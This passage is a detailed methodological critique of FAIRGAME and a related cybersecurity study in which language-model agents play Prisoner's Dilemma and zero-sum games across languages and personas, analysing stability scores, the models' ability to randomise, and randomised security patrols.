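The most serious mismatch is in I_V. Its description refers to repetitions of the same scenario, but its formula takes the variance of all the results, which mixes languages, personas and versions of the game. In the example, the two English repetitions average 2 and 3, and the two Arabic ones 6 and 5. The variance between repetitions is therefore 0.25 in each language, but I_V is 4. Most of the 4 comes from the difference between languages, which C_I is supposed to measure, and from changes within games, which V_R is supposed to measure. Using each game's average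 penalty instead of the individual rounds would still give a variance of 2.5, ten times the variance between repetitions.

A model can thus have a high I_V even if it gives the same answer every time a researcher reruns a scenario. For example, if it always cooperates when given a cooperative persona and always defects when given a selfish one, its results vary greatly over the whole set of scenarios. Separating the sources of variation requires splitting the variance into components, a standard statistical method that FAIRGAME doesn't use.

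The description of C_I refers to a standard deviation, but the formula contains a variance (1.5 and 2.25 respectively in the example). The choice can change which model looks more stable, because variance gives more weight to large differences. Suppose one model's results have a standard deviation across languages of 0 with one persona pair and 5 with another, while a second model's results have 3 with both. The first model has the lower average standard deviation (2.5 against 3), but the second has the lower average variance (9 against 12.5).

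The formula for C_I also has no index for the repetition or the version of the game. The natural solution is to average over repetitions before comparing languages, as above. Comparing the languages separately for each repetition would instead give variances of 4 and 1 in the example, which average 2.5 rather than 2.25. With only ten repetitions, chance also shifts the average for each language, so C_I would usually be above 0 even for a model that behaves identically in every language.

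C_I compares languages before it averages over persona pairs, so opposite effects in different pairs do not cancel out. If Arabic raises the penalties of cooperative pairs and lowers those of selfish pairs by the same amount, C_I registers both effects. But C_I averages over rounds before it compares languages, so opposite differences in different rounds can cancel out. If the penalties are 2, 2, 6, 6 in English and 6, 6, 2, 2 in Arabic, the agents start by cooperating and end by defecting in English, and do the reverse in Arabic. They behave differently in every round, but both averages are 4 and C_I is 0.

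V_R also does not fully match its description, because variance ignores the order of the values. The sequences 2, 2, 6, 6 and 2, 6, 2, 6 both have a variance of 4, although the first changes once between consecutive rounds and the second changes three times. A model that learns from early mistakes and then plays steadily can therefore have the same V_R as one that keeps switching.

The paper calls y in S_P the "results", which could mean penalties or choices. If y means penalties, S_P can be above zero even when agents behave identically in both versions of the game. Two agents who always cooperate are penalised 5 per round in the harsh version and 2 in the mild one, so their S_P is 3 before normalisation. Two agents who always defect are penalised 8 in both, so their S_P is 0. This problem disappears if y records choices, as the paper's charts of play over the rounds do, with 1 for defection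 and −1 for cooperation.

Buscemi and colleagues treat higher values of all four scores as worse. This makes sense for variation between languages, since the translated game should be the same game. It is questionable for variation between payoffs, because cooperation is worth more in the mild version and a sensible player may respond to that. The researchers themselves describe more cooperation in the mild version as consistent with the theory of repeated games. Payoff scaling experiments avoid this ambiguity by multiplying every payoff by the same number, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) used FAIRGAME for such a test.

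### Division by the largest value

The paper defines Z only as a maximum. This most naturally means the highest value among the models compared, so the least stable model always scores 1. The zero-sum results of Proverbio and colleagues fit this reading, because the highest value of each score is exactly 1. But in their Prisoner's Dilemma results, the highest C_I is 0.79, so they must have divided by something else or included other results in the maximum.

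If Z is the maximum among the models, a model's score depends on the other models in the comparison. For example, three models with C_I values of 1, 2 and 4 before normalisation would score 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Without the third model, the first two would score 0.5 and 1. A score of 1 means only that a model is the least consistent in the group, even if every model in it is almost perfectly consistent. One therefore cannot compare scores from different games, or track a model's score over time as the set of models changes.

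The order of the models on any single score does stay the same when a competitor joins or leaves. Their overall order may not. Buscemi and colleagues present the scores as radar plots, in which each score is a distance from the centre along its own axis and lines connect the four points. They suggest that the area inside the lines indicates overall performance, with a smaller area being better. With four axes at right angles, the area is

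½ × (s₁ + s₃) × (s₂ + s₄),

where s₁ and s₃ are the scores on one pair of opposite axes and s₂ and s₄ those on the other.

Suppose models P and Q both score 1 on C_I and V_R, and these two axes lie opposite each other. The area then equals I_V + S_P. P's area is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and Q's is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so Q looks slightly better because its area is smaller. If we add a third model with twice P's S_P and no higher values on the other scores, P's S_P falls to 0.5 and Q's to 0.2. P now looks better, with an area of 1.0 against Q's 1.2.

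The area also depends on the order of the axes. A model that scores 1 on two opposite axes and 0 on the other two has an area of 0, as a perfectly stable model does. If the two high scores were on neighbouring axes, the area would be 0.5.

### What the scores showed

The paper shows the scores only as radar plots, without numbers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Mistral Large had the highest I_V and V_R, and GPT-4o had the highest S_P. Llama 3.1 405B was the most stable model overall. In the Battle of the Sexes, the researchers left out S_P because there was only one set of payoffs. Mistral had the highest C_I there, meaning its results depended most on the language, and Claude had the highest V_R. Llama's results varied noticeably overall but little between languages or rounds.

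The unequal sampling settings make these rankings hard to attribute to the models themselves. Part of Llama's stability may come from its top-p limit. Mistral had the lowest temperature, which should have made its repetitions more alike, yet it had the highest I_V in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One plausible explanation is that its behaviour differed strongly between scenarios, which raises I_V even if repetitions of the same scenario hardly vary.

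The same explanation could resolve an apparent contradiction about GPT-4o in the Battle of the Sexes. Buscemi and colleagues call its final results very precise when discussing the bar charts, which show each scenario separately, but call its I_V substantial and comparable to Mistral's when discussing the scores. Both descriptions can be correct if GPT-4o's results varied little between repetitions of the same scenario but a lot between scenarios.

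Claude had a high V_R in that game, but it also came closest to perfect coordination. If its agents improved over the rounds or took turns choosing each other's favourite, their payoffs would vary for a good reason. Llama varied little between rounds and remained largely uncoordinated to the end. Buscemi and colleagues note that reducing a model's fluctuations may also keep it from evolving over the rounds. When players have to coordinate by trial and error, an agent that never changes its choice can get the best possible V_R and a reward of 0 in every round.

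## The cybersecurity study of August to December 2025

Four months after FAIRGAME appeared, the same six researchers used it to examine whether language models could stand in for attackers and defenders in security simulations. Proverbio and colleagues posted a preprint in August 2025 and published a longer version in *Frontiers in Computer Science* on 11 December. They ran the one-round zero-sum game and the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, and kept FAIRGAME's models, languages and personas so that readers could compare the two studies' results. They dropped the score S_P, which requires a harsh and a mild version of the same game.

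In the journal version, Proverbio and colleagues present language models as a complement to established methods. A conventional game-theoretic program calculates the best strategy from explicit payoffs, while a language model can work from a written description of the players and their aims. The researchers therefore suggest using language models to invent scenarios, play the attacker in exercises (red-teaming) and advise analysts.

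### Security problems behind the two games

Security researchers have used zero-sum games to study jamming, in which an attacker drowns out a radio signal with interference. Suppose a transmitter and a jammer each pick one of two channels, and the jammer blocks the message only if both pick the same one. This is the study's zero-sum game, with the jammer as player 1. Other applications include eavesdropping, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until its users can't reach it) and hardware Trojans (malicious circuits hidden in a chip).

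Intrusion detection fits the payoffs less well. The defender wants to monitor the network exactly when the attacker strikes, so here the defender, not the attacker, wants the choices to match. But in every cell of the table, one side gains 2 and the other loses 2. The defender therefore loses as much from an hour of needless monitoring as from a missed break-in, though in practice a missed break-in is usually far more expensive.

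The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma represents threat-information sharing, with players deciding in each round whether to share or withhold. Researchers have also applied the game to wireless networks in which devices forward each other's messages. Each device has an incentive to rely on the others and forward nothing itself, and if many do this, the network can fail much as it would under a denial-of-service attack.

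Proverbio and colleagues acknowledge that two games with two options each leave out much of real security work, such as multi-stage attacks, asymmetric information and networks with many parties.

### Prompts without security content

None of these security problems appears in the prompts. The English template for the zero-sum game states only that the agents are "fulfilling a task" that requires a choice between two options, and then lists the payoffs. The template for the Prisoner's Dilemma uses the traditional story of two people under arrest. Neither includes a network, an attack or a defence. The players are called agent1 and agent2. The researchers explain that names like "attacker" could have changed the models' behaviour, and they leave such names to future work.

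This is a reasonable design for a study of abstract games, but Proverbio and colleagues write that they "specialize the game narratives, roles and prompts to representative security settings". Elsewhere they write that they used the classical versions of the games "to be as generic as possible", and the templates they print are generic. The results therefore describe how the models play two abstract games. The study did not test whether the same models would make the same choices when cast as a network's defender or intruder. A model told to attack a network might refuse to play at all, which is unlikely when the choice is between A and B.

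The zero-sum template also makes the agent's task harder than it needs to be. The Prisoner's Dilemma prompt lists the penalties that "you" will get, but the zero-sum prompt lists payoffs for "Agent1" and "Agent2", so the model first has to work out which agent it is. A model that confuses them will aim for the wrong outcome, and its mistake will look like a strategic choice in the results.

The personas are hard to interpret in this game too. A cooperative agent has an obvious action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, B, but the zero-sum game has no cooperative action because whatever one player wins, the other loses. The meaning of "cooperative" is therefore left to each model's interpretation, which may change with the language.

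### Results in the zero-sum game

The researchers plot only agent 1's average payoff, since agent 2's is the same number with the opposite sign. The average shows how often the agents made the same choice. It is +2 if they always did, 0 if they did half the time, and −2 if they never did.

When both agents were cooperative, agent 1's average was mostly negative, so the agents usually made different choices. The exceptions were GPT-4o in English, Llama in French, and Claude in Arabic and Chinese. Vietnamese was the only language in which all four models had negative averages. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that the models may vary less in Vietnamese because they were probably trained on less of it. They did not test this, and scarce training data could just as well make a model more erratic. With the other persona pairs, they found hardly any pattern that held across models and languages.

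The negative averages reveal something about how the two copies of a model played. Suppose both copies choose A with the same probability p, independently of each other. They match with probability p² + (1 − p)² and differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so agent 1's expected payoff is

2[p² + (1 − p)²] − 2[2p(1 − p)] = 2(2p − 1)²,

which is never negative. If agent 1's average is clearly below zero, the copy playing agent 1 must have had different leanings from the copy playing agent 2. In a cooperative pair, the two prompts differ only in the players' names. The model must therefore have responded to its name, or to the payoffs that go with it.

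The scores for this game are as follows. Lower values are supposed to mean more stable behaviour.

| Model | I_V | C_I |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 1 |

GPT-4o has the lowest I_V and the highest C_I, while Mistral's results depend least on the language. If the researchers followed their formula, C_I compares variances, which makes the differences look larger than they are in payoff points. Mistral's variance between languages is 29 per cent of GPT-4o's, but its standard deviation is 54 per cent of GPT-4o's (√0.29 ≈ 0.54).

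I_V reveals very little in this game. Every payoff is +2 or −2, so its square is always 4, and the variance of all of agent 1's payoffs is

Var(y) = 4 − M²,

where M is agent 1's average over all the games. If the researchers applied the formula to individual payoffs, I_V depends only on M. (They cannot have pooled the payoffs of both agents, because M would then be 0 and every model would have the same I_V.) Imagine a model whose two copies always match in half of the scenarios and never match in the other half. Its M is 0 and its I_V is as high as possible, yet it would give the same result every time someone reran a scenario. The I_V values in the table are therefore not evidence of how much the models varied between repetitions. How much they *should* vary is a separate question.

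### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The agents tended to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and penalties were generally lowest in English. Proverbio and colleagues interpret the lower penalties as a sign of more consistent cooperation in the models' main training language.

Llama and GPT-4o each had fairly similar penalties across all five languages, although GPT-4o's mixed pairs (one cooperative agent and one selfish) had lower penalties in French than in Arabic or Chinese. Claude's and Mistral's penalties varied more by language. The largest difference was between English and the other four languages for Claude's cooperative pairs.

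The personas did not always have the intended effect. Selfish pairs of Mistral agents had lower penalties than cooperative pairs, so the agents cooperated more when the prompt told them to be selfish. Llama agents showed nearly the opposite pattern, especially when they knew the number of rounds. Giving a simulated partner organisation a cooperative persona therefore does not guarantee that it will share more information.

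Penalties varied less when both agents had the same persona than in mixed pairs. The researchers count this among the signs that language-model agents can behave unpredictably, but the difference in personas could explain it more simply. If the cooperative agent always cooperates and the selfish one always defects, they finish with penalties of 100 and 0. A plot that pools these penalties would show the widest possible spread, even though both agents were perfectly predictable.

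Over the ten rounds, Claude, Llama and Mistral became more cooperative. GPT-4o started out relatively cooperative and became less so. Claude settled within a few rounds, which the researchers interpret as either fast adaptation or a reluctance to explore alternatives. On a scale from −1 to 1, all four models ended near zero.

The meaning of zero depends on what the scale measures. According to the article's text, −1 and 1 are the lowest and highest possible penalties, so zero is a penalty of 5 per round. Proverbio and colleagues published the same article in a journal, and according to the chart description on the journal's web page, the scale measures choices, with 1 for A and −1 for B, so zero means that the agents cooperated half the time. An average penalty of 5 can occur with less cooperation than that. The agents would cooperate 25 per cent of the time if they always made the same choice,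 and 50 per cent only if they never did.

The researchers report a C_I of 0.37 for GPT-4o, 0.42 for Llama and 0.79 for Claude. They describe the first two scores as the lowest and Claude's as the highest, so Mistral's must lie between 0.42 and 0.79. They show I_V and V_R only in a radar plot. They describe Mistral as variable from round to round, and both Mistral and Claude as more variable over the experiments than GPT-4o and Llama.

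### A different order in each game

Language affected GPT-4o's results most in the zero-sum game and least in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model | Rank by C_I, zero-sum game | Rank by C_I, Prisoner's Dilemma | Difference d | d² |
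|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

(Rank 1 is the most stable model.) With n models, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 14) / (4 × 15) = −0.4.

These two games provide no support for assuming that a ranking of models in one carries over to the other. The correlation of −0.4 also does not show that stability in one game goes with instability in the other. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, and 9 of those give a correlation of −0.4 or lower, so chance alone would produce such a result more than a third of the time. Even perfect agreement would occur by chance 1 time in 24.

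Buscemi and colleagues found that Mistral's results depended on the language more than any other model's in the Battle of the Sexes, but less than any other model's in the zero-sum game. The most language-dependent model was therefore different in each of the three games: Mistral in the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4o in the zero-sum game and Claude in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Two differences between the games may explain this. The cooperative persona suggests an action in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the zero-sum game. The games also differ in their number of rounds. If translation changes one agent's choice in the zero-sum game, the payoff for the whole game flips between −2 and +2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one changed choice directly affects only one of the ten rounds, although the opponent may react to it later. The study was not designed to separate these explanations.

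Proverbio and colleagues note that the order changes and conclude that researchers need to test each case. But a passage in the journal version, absent from the preprint, conflicts with this conclusion. There they write that the models have "robust behavioral signatures" that persist in security settings, and they give GPT-4o as an example of a model with consistently lower C_I. The table beside this passage lists GPT-4o's C_I as 1, the highest of the four models. Their advice on which model to use for which security task relies on the same interpretation.

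The cybersecurity study also suggests that a model that leans towards defection might overestimate the likelihood of attacks in intrusion detection and raise more false alarms. But it models intrusion detection as a zero-sum game, in which no action counts as defection. The prediction therefore assumes that a tendency measured in the Prisoner's Dilemma carries over to a different kind of game, and the rankings give little reason to expect that.

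### What the two versions leave unclear

It is hard to work out how many games the researchers ran. They count 18 distinct games per model and 7,200 decisions per round:

18 × 10 repetitions × 4 models × 5 languages × 2 agents = 7,200.

The 18 games in the FAIRGAME experiment came from three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but this study had only one. Its three persona pairs and two conditions for the number of rounds make 6 Prisoner's Dilemma games. The zero-sum game always lasts one round, so it adds only 3. By this count, the agents made 24,000 decisions in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1,200 in the zero-sum game, compared with 72,000 and 7,200 based on the article's figures.

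The total would be 18 if the researchers had also run every game both with and without telling the agents their opponent's persona (12 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 6 for the zero-sum game). But according to the methods section, the agents never knew their opponent's persona. The results section nevertheless describes the main Prisoner's Dilemma chart as a comparison of games with and without this knowledge. The chart probably compares known and unknown numbers of rounds instead, which is how the web page describes it. The publisher produced such descriptions with the help of AI, so this one is weak evidence by itself, but the researchers' discussion of the results also refers to the number of rounds.

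The identity of two of the models is also uncertain. The article switches between the names GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so a reader cannot tell which had the C_I of 1. For the fourth model, the preprint lists Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, with a version name that belongs to another model ("gemini-1.5-flash-latest"), but reports results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The journal version lists Claude. All the printed scores are the same in both versions, so the researchers probably corrected the list without running new games. They may have left the old settings in place. The journal version gives Claude a temperature of 0.9, the value the preprint gave for Gemini, while Buscemi and colleagues list 1.0 for Claude.

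The highest C_I in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.79. Division by the maximum should have made it 1, so the divisor is unknown. If the researchers divided all four values by the same number, their order is still correct and Claude's variance between languages is about twice GPT-4o's (0.79 / 0.37 = 2.1). If they used different divisors, even the order may be wrong.

The study is also somewhat inconsistent about which scores it uses. According to the methods section, C_I is the only score for the zero-sum game, because the others concern changes over rounds, but the results also include I_V.

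Proverbio and colleagues do not say whether they ran the Prisoner's Dilemma again or reused games from the FAIRGAME experiment. The penalties, languages, personas and number of repetitions are the same, and both papers date the models to February 2025. If the games are the same, agreement between the papers is not a replication. However, Buscemi and colleagues report that Mistral's cooperation was stable over the rounds of the conventional version, while Proverbio and colleagues report that it increased. The papers also report opposite effects of knowing the number of rounds. Either new runs gave different results, or the researchers summarised the same data differently.

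### Whether the order holds across repetitions

Proverbio and colleagues write in the journal version that the order of the four models stays the same "from run to run" in both games, and that the credible intervals are narrow compared with the differences between models. (A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and some prior assumptions.) The preprint has the same scores but not this claim about stability. The claim would answer many doubts about a study with ten repetitions per scenario, but the article does not include the intervals or the scores for individual repetitions, or explain how the researchers calculated the intervals.

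The claim is hard to accept for the zero-sum game without seeing the numbers. If one calculates C_I from a single repetition of each scenario, each language contributes one payoff of +2 or −2 per persona pair. The variance across the five languages is then 0 if all five payoffs agree, 2.56 if one differs from the rest, and 3.84 if two do. Before normalisation, C_I is the average of these variances over the three persona pairs, so one different choice in one game can change it by 0.43 or 0.85.

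The gap between Llama and Claude in the published table is 0.12. If GPT-4o's value was the divisor, this corresponds to at most 0.12 × 3.84 = 0.46 before normalisation, so one different choice could close most of the gap or reverse it. The order would hold in all ten repetitions only if the models' choices hardly varied or happened to vary in ways that preserved it, but the researchers describe GPT-4o's play in English as rather random. They may have used a less strict test, such as leaving out one repetition at a time and recalculating the scores from the other nine. The order could more easily hold under that test, but this would be a weaker result than the article's wording suggests.

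Anyone with the records of the individual games could check the claim by calculating the scores ten times, each time from one repetition of every scenario, and counting how often the order changes. The preprint's data statement lists only FAIRGAME's code, with example configuration files and templates, but the journal version names a separate GitHub repository for the study's datasets. Until someone publishes this recalculation, only the researchers' own statement supports the claim.

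## Games in which a good player must vary its choice

FAIRGAME's scores rise with variation, which it counts as a fault. In the zero-sum game, however, a player that never varies its choice is easy to beat, so a low score can indicate bad play. Proverbio and colleagues acknowledge that the best strategy in this game is mixed.

### Why perfect play gets the worst score

Player 1 wins 2 if the choices match and loses 2 if they differ. If player 2 chooses A with probability q, player 1 can expect

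2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2

from choosing A, and 2 − 4q from choosing B. When q is above one half, player 1 does best by always choosing A, but then player 2 would do better by always choosing B. When q is below one half, the same happens with the actions swapped. Only at q = 1/2 does player 1 have no reason to prefer either action. The same argument applies to player 1's own probability p, so in equilibrium both players choose each action half the time.

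For any p and q, player 1's expected payoff is 2(2p − 1)(2q − 1). At p = 1/2 this is 0 whatever player 2 does, so choosing the two actions with equal probability protects a player against every opponent. A defender who always picks the same action loses 2 in every round to an attacker who has noticed the pattern.

Equilibrium play gives an average payoff M of 0, so the variance, 4 − M², is 4. This is the largest variance possible in this game, and so the worst raw I_V. If player 1 instead always chooses A against an opponent that always chooses B, it loses with a payoff of −2 every time, but the variance is 0 and its raw I_V is the best possible.

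A predictable agent is safe only as long as its opponent doesn't know which model and prompt it is facing. An opponent who does know can send the same prompt to the same commercial model a hundred times before attacking, and so learn which choice to expect. This matters even though the study's game lasted a single round. A fixed choice is no mistake in a single round against a stranger who randomises equally, because both actions then have an expected payoff of 0.

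### What payoffs hide

Suppose both players always choose A in English and B in French. Player 1 receives +2 in every game in both languages, so C_I is 0 even though the language changed every choice.

Payoffs also cannot show which player is randomising. If one player picks each action half the time, the choices match half the time whatever the other player does. The payoffs therefore look the same whether player 1, player 2 or both randomise, even though a player who doesn't randomise can be exploited. Calculating scores from the actions in FAIRGAME's logs would avoid this problem.

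Action frequencies can also mislead when they are pooled over different prompts. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six language models play several versions of matching pennies, the traditional name for games like the zero-sum game in the cybersecurity study, including one that is strategically identical to that game. Each order of the two options appeared in half the prompts, and the models reasoned before answering. As the player who wins by matching, Gemma 4 31B chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 of its answers, and the other five models did so at least 96 per cent of the time. Each action was therefore chosen almost exactly half the time, as in equilibrium, but an opponent who had seen the prompt could have predicted nearly every choice.

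### Stable probabilities instead of stable choices

In games like this, an agent should vary its choices while keeping the probability of each choice stable. A measure of stability across languages therefore has to compare these probabilities.

Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For action probabilities P in one language and Q in another, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

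TV = ½ Σ_a |P(a) − Q(a)|.

If an agent chooses A with a probability of 50 per cent in English and 80 per cent in French, the distance between the two languages is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the agent never makes the same choice in both languages. The pair that switched from A in English to B in French, which had a C_I of 0, would therefore have the maximum distance of 1. The same comparison works for other rates, such as how often an agent bluffs in a card game.

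A distance of 0 doesn't mean that the agent plays well, because an agent that always chooses A in both languages also has a distance of 0. For that one needs exploitability, which is the amount an opponent could gain, compared with its equilibrium payoff, by knowing the agent's probabilities and choosing the best response. If player 1 chooses A 80 per cent of the time, player 2 should always choose B, for an average of

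0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 per round.

Player 2's equilibrium payoff is 0, so player 1's exploitability is 1.2. It would be 0 if player 1 chose A half the time, and 2 if player 1 always chose A. In this game, exploitability is four times the distance between player 1's probability of choosing A and 0.5 (4 × 0.3 = 1.2). In a game with unequal payoffs, a departure of the same size from equilibrium can produce higher or lower exploitability.

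Exploitability has to be calculated separately for each prompt. An agent that always chooses A in English and B in French appears to split its choices evenly in data pooled across the two languages, but it loses 2 per round to any opponent who knows which language it is using.

Small samples can also make a model look more exploitable than it is. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads differs from five by 1.23 on average. A perfect randomiser would therefore seem to have an exploitability of about 4 × 0.123 = 0.49 when measured over ten repetitions. Foster avoids this by using half of a model's answers to choose the opponent's action and the other half to measure what that action earns.

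In a repeated game, the order of choices also matters. If the equilibrium is to choose A and B equally often, a player that always alternates between them matches those frequencies exactly but is predictable. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a related warning that play close to equilibrium can coexist with systematic exploitation.

### Can models randomise when told to?

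Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate calls for each probability. The models answered "0" nearly every time when the stated probability was 49 per cent, and switched to "1" just above 50 per cent. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to the maximum of 2 made almost no difference.

GPT-4o, one of the models in the cybersecurity study, has the same difficulty. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked it 200 times for one of two answers with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. It gave the likelier answer almost every time, which put its answers at a total variation distance of 0.3 from the target. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70 and 30 per cent. Across five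 such tasks, the average distance was 0.03 for descriptions and at least 0.43 for sampled answers with each of the eight prompts they used.

The softmax formula shows why raising the temperature T helps so little. On some of the targets Jang and colleagues tried, the top token's score exceeded the next one's by more than 14. Probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent require that difference divided by T to equal ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85, so T would have to be over 16, but the provider allows at most 2. A higher temperature also pushes choices towards an even split, which is the wrong target whenever the equilibrium is uneven.

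These findings are compatible with GPT-4o's nearly random play in English in the zero-sum game, because a model can vary its choices when it has no strong preference and still be unable to vary them by a required amount.

Letting a model see its earlier choices brings its totals closer to the intended split but makes individual choices easier to predict. When Foster asked for an even split over ten decisions and showed each model its previous answers, five of the six models switched actions in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action, whereas fair coin tosses would produce an even split in about 12 of 48. If a player in the zero-sum game switches 90 per cent of the time, an opponent who always bets on a switch would gain 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 per round on average.

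The obvious remedy is to give the model a random-number generator. Foster offered one that returned a number between 0 and 1 and let the models decide whether and how to use it. When the prompt stated the probabilities, all six models used the tool almost every time, and their choice frequencies matched those probabilities about as closely as random sampling allows.

The tool helped less in the games, where the models first had to work out the right probabilities. Foster varied the matching player's prize for one of its two winning outcomes. In equilibrium, a larger prize doesn't change how often that player should choose the action, because the player's probabilities only have to keep the opponent indifferent. Without the tool, all six models chose the action with the largest prize at least 95 per cent of the time. In an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt, 96 per cent of people chose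 it. In many of the replies that Foster read, the models calculated the equilibrium and then argued for a single action anyway. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

The table gives the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over all versions of the game and both roles.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
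|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 | 3.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 | 11.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 |

With the tool, the gains against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma 4 remained exploitable largely because it rarely used the tool. When the prize was larger than in the symmetric version, it used the tool in only 7 per cent of its decisions.

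None of these experiments varied the language. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) did so with a simpler task, asking six models for a random number in seven languages. The models often returned the same few numbers, and the distribution of answers changed significantly with the language. An agent's mix of actions could plausibly change with the language too, though picking a number involves no opponent and no payoffs.

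### Do more capable models vary less?

Some evidence suggests that training models to follow instructions makes them easier to predict in such games. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base versions of Llama 3.1, trained only to continue text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read the model's probabilities and chose the move most likely to beat it. The score was the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, so a player choosing uniformly at random would average 0. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored −15.0, and Meta's instruction-trained version scored −50.1. Models with better scores on a popular leaderboard tended to do worse in the games.

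Size seems to matter less than the additional training. The base model and all three versions trained with another method, Tulu, lost by less at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. Only Meta's instruction-trained version lost by more. Jang and colleagues found that training had a similar effect on OLMo-2. Its average distance from the requested probabilities rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive stages of instruction training. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code, but no instruction training, sampled about as well as its base model. All the models in this comparison were small, and the base models were unreliable too.

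Reasoning before answering made choices more predictable, although it usually improves results on difficult problems. Qwen3.8's average error on Foster's stated probabilities rose from 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately to 18.4 when it reasoned first.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, describes earlier work as showing that greater capability leads to more deterministic play, but the paper's own results are mixed. Among Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models varied more in their first contribution to a shared pot. However, the largest model answered about 44.4 at every temperature in the game of guessing two thirds of the average. Neither game requires a player to randomise, so these results show only how much models vary, not whether they vary well. Together, these studies support a link between predictability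 and instruction training or reasoning, but not the broader claim that larger models are always more predictable.

### Randomised patrols

Security forces were using software to randomise their choices before language models existed. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes ARMOR, a program that the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using in August 2007 to randomise the placement of checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. A related program, IRIS, assigns air marshals to flights. By January 2009, checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR had inspected 285,589 vehicles, which suggests that the police relied on the program but doesn't show that it prevented attacks.

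The programs treat security as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to a set of probabilities and the attacker observes them before choosing a target. An even split is usually wrong because some targets are worth more than others. In an example from Jain and colleagues, an attacker gains 30 at an unguarded target and loses 10 at a guarded one. If the defender guards the target with probability c, the attacker's expected gain is 30(1 − c) − 10c = 30 − 40c. Suppose the defender has only one patrol to cover both this target and a less valuable one, where the attacker gains 10 if it is unguarded and loses 10 if it is guarded. The patrol guards the second target with probability 1 − c, so the attacker's expected gain there is 10 − 20(1 − c).

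With an even split, the attacker chooses the valuable target and expects 10. To leave the attacker as little as possible, the defender should make the two targets equally attractive:

30 − 40c = 10 − 20(1 − c), so c = 2/3.

The attacker then expects only 3.3 from either target. The patrol's location is still unpredictable on any given day, but the probability of each location is fixed and deliberately chosen.

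ARMOR calculates the probabilities and draws the schedule, so officers don't have to randomise it themselves. Jain and colleagues note that people are bad at randomising and fall into patterns. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) write in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that users can adjust or override a schedule to suit local conditions, although frequent changes could reintroduce their habits. Foster similarly advises giving a language model the right probabilities, if they are known, and a randomiser. Proverbio and colleagues also consider conventional game-theoretic programs well suited to patrol scheduling.

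### Tasks that need the same answer every time

Other security tasks do need repeatable answers, which is the best argument for a score on which lower is better. An incident-response playbook, which tells staff what to do after a break-in, is of little use if its steps change each time someone asks for them. In triage, analysts sort security alerts by urgency. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of labelling an alert urgent, two runs will agree only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time, so the alert's priority will depend partly on chance.

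The agreement rate is useful for both kinds of task if the target fits the task. The target should be 100 per cent for triage, provided the answer is also right, and 50 per cent for the zero-sum game. In one of Foster's games, copies of Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed every time, although the equilibrium rate was 78 per cent. That consistency would be welcome in triage, but in the game it made the model's choice completely predictable to an opponent.

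Even triage can involve an opponent. An attacker who learns that a certain kind of alert always comes last can disguise a break-in so that it triggers that kind. A security team can deal with this by ranking alerts consistently and having analysts inspect a random sample of the lowest-ranked ones.

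## Separating chance variation from the effect of language

Averages over ten games vary by chance, so a difference between the English and Arabic averages does not by itself show that the language matters. Statisticians have standard methods for this problem, and researchers have recently adapted several of them to language models. These methods all depend on separating the variation between repetitions of one scenario from the variation between scenarios.

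### Two models with the same total variance

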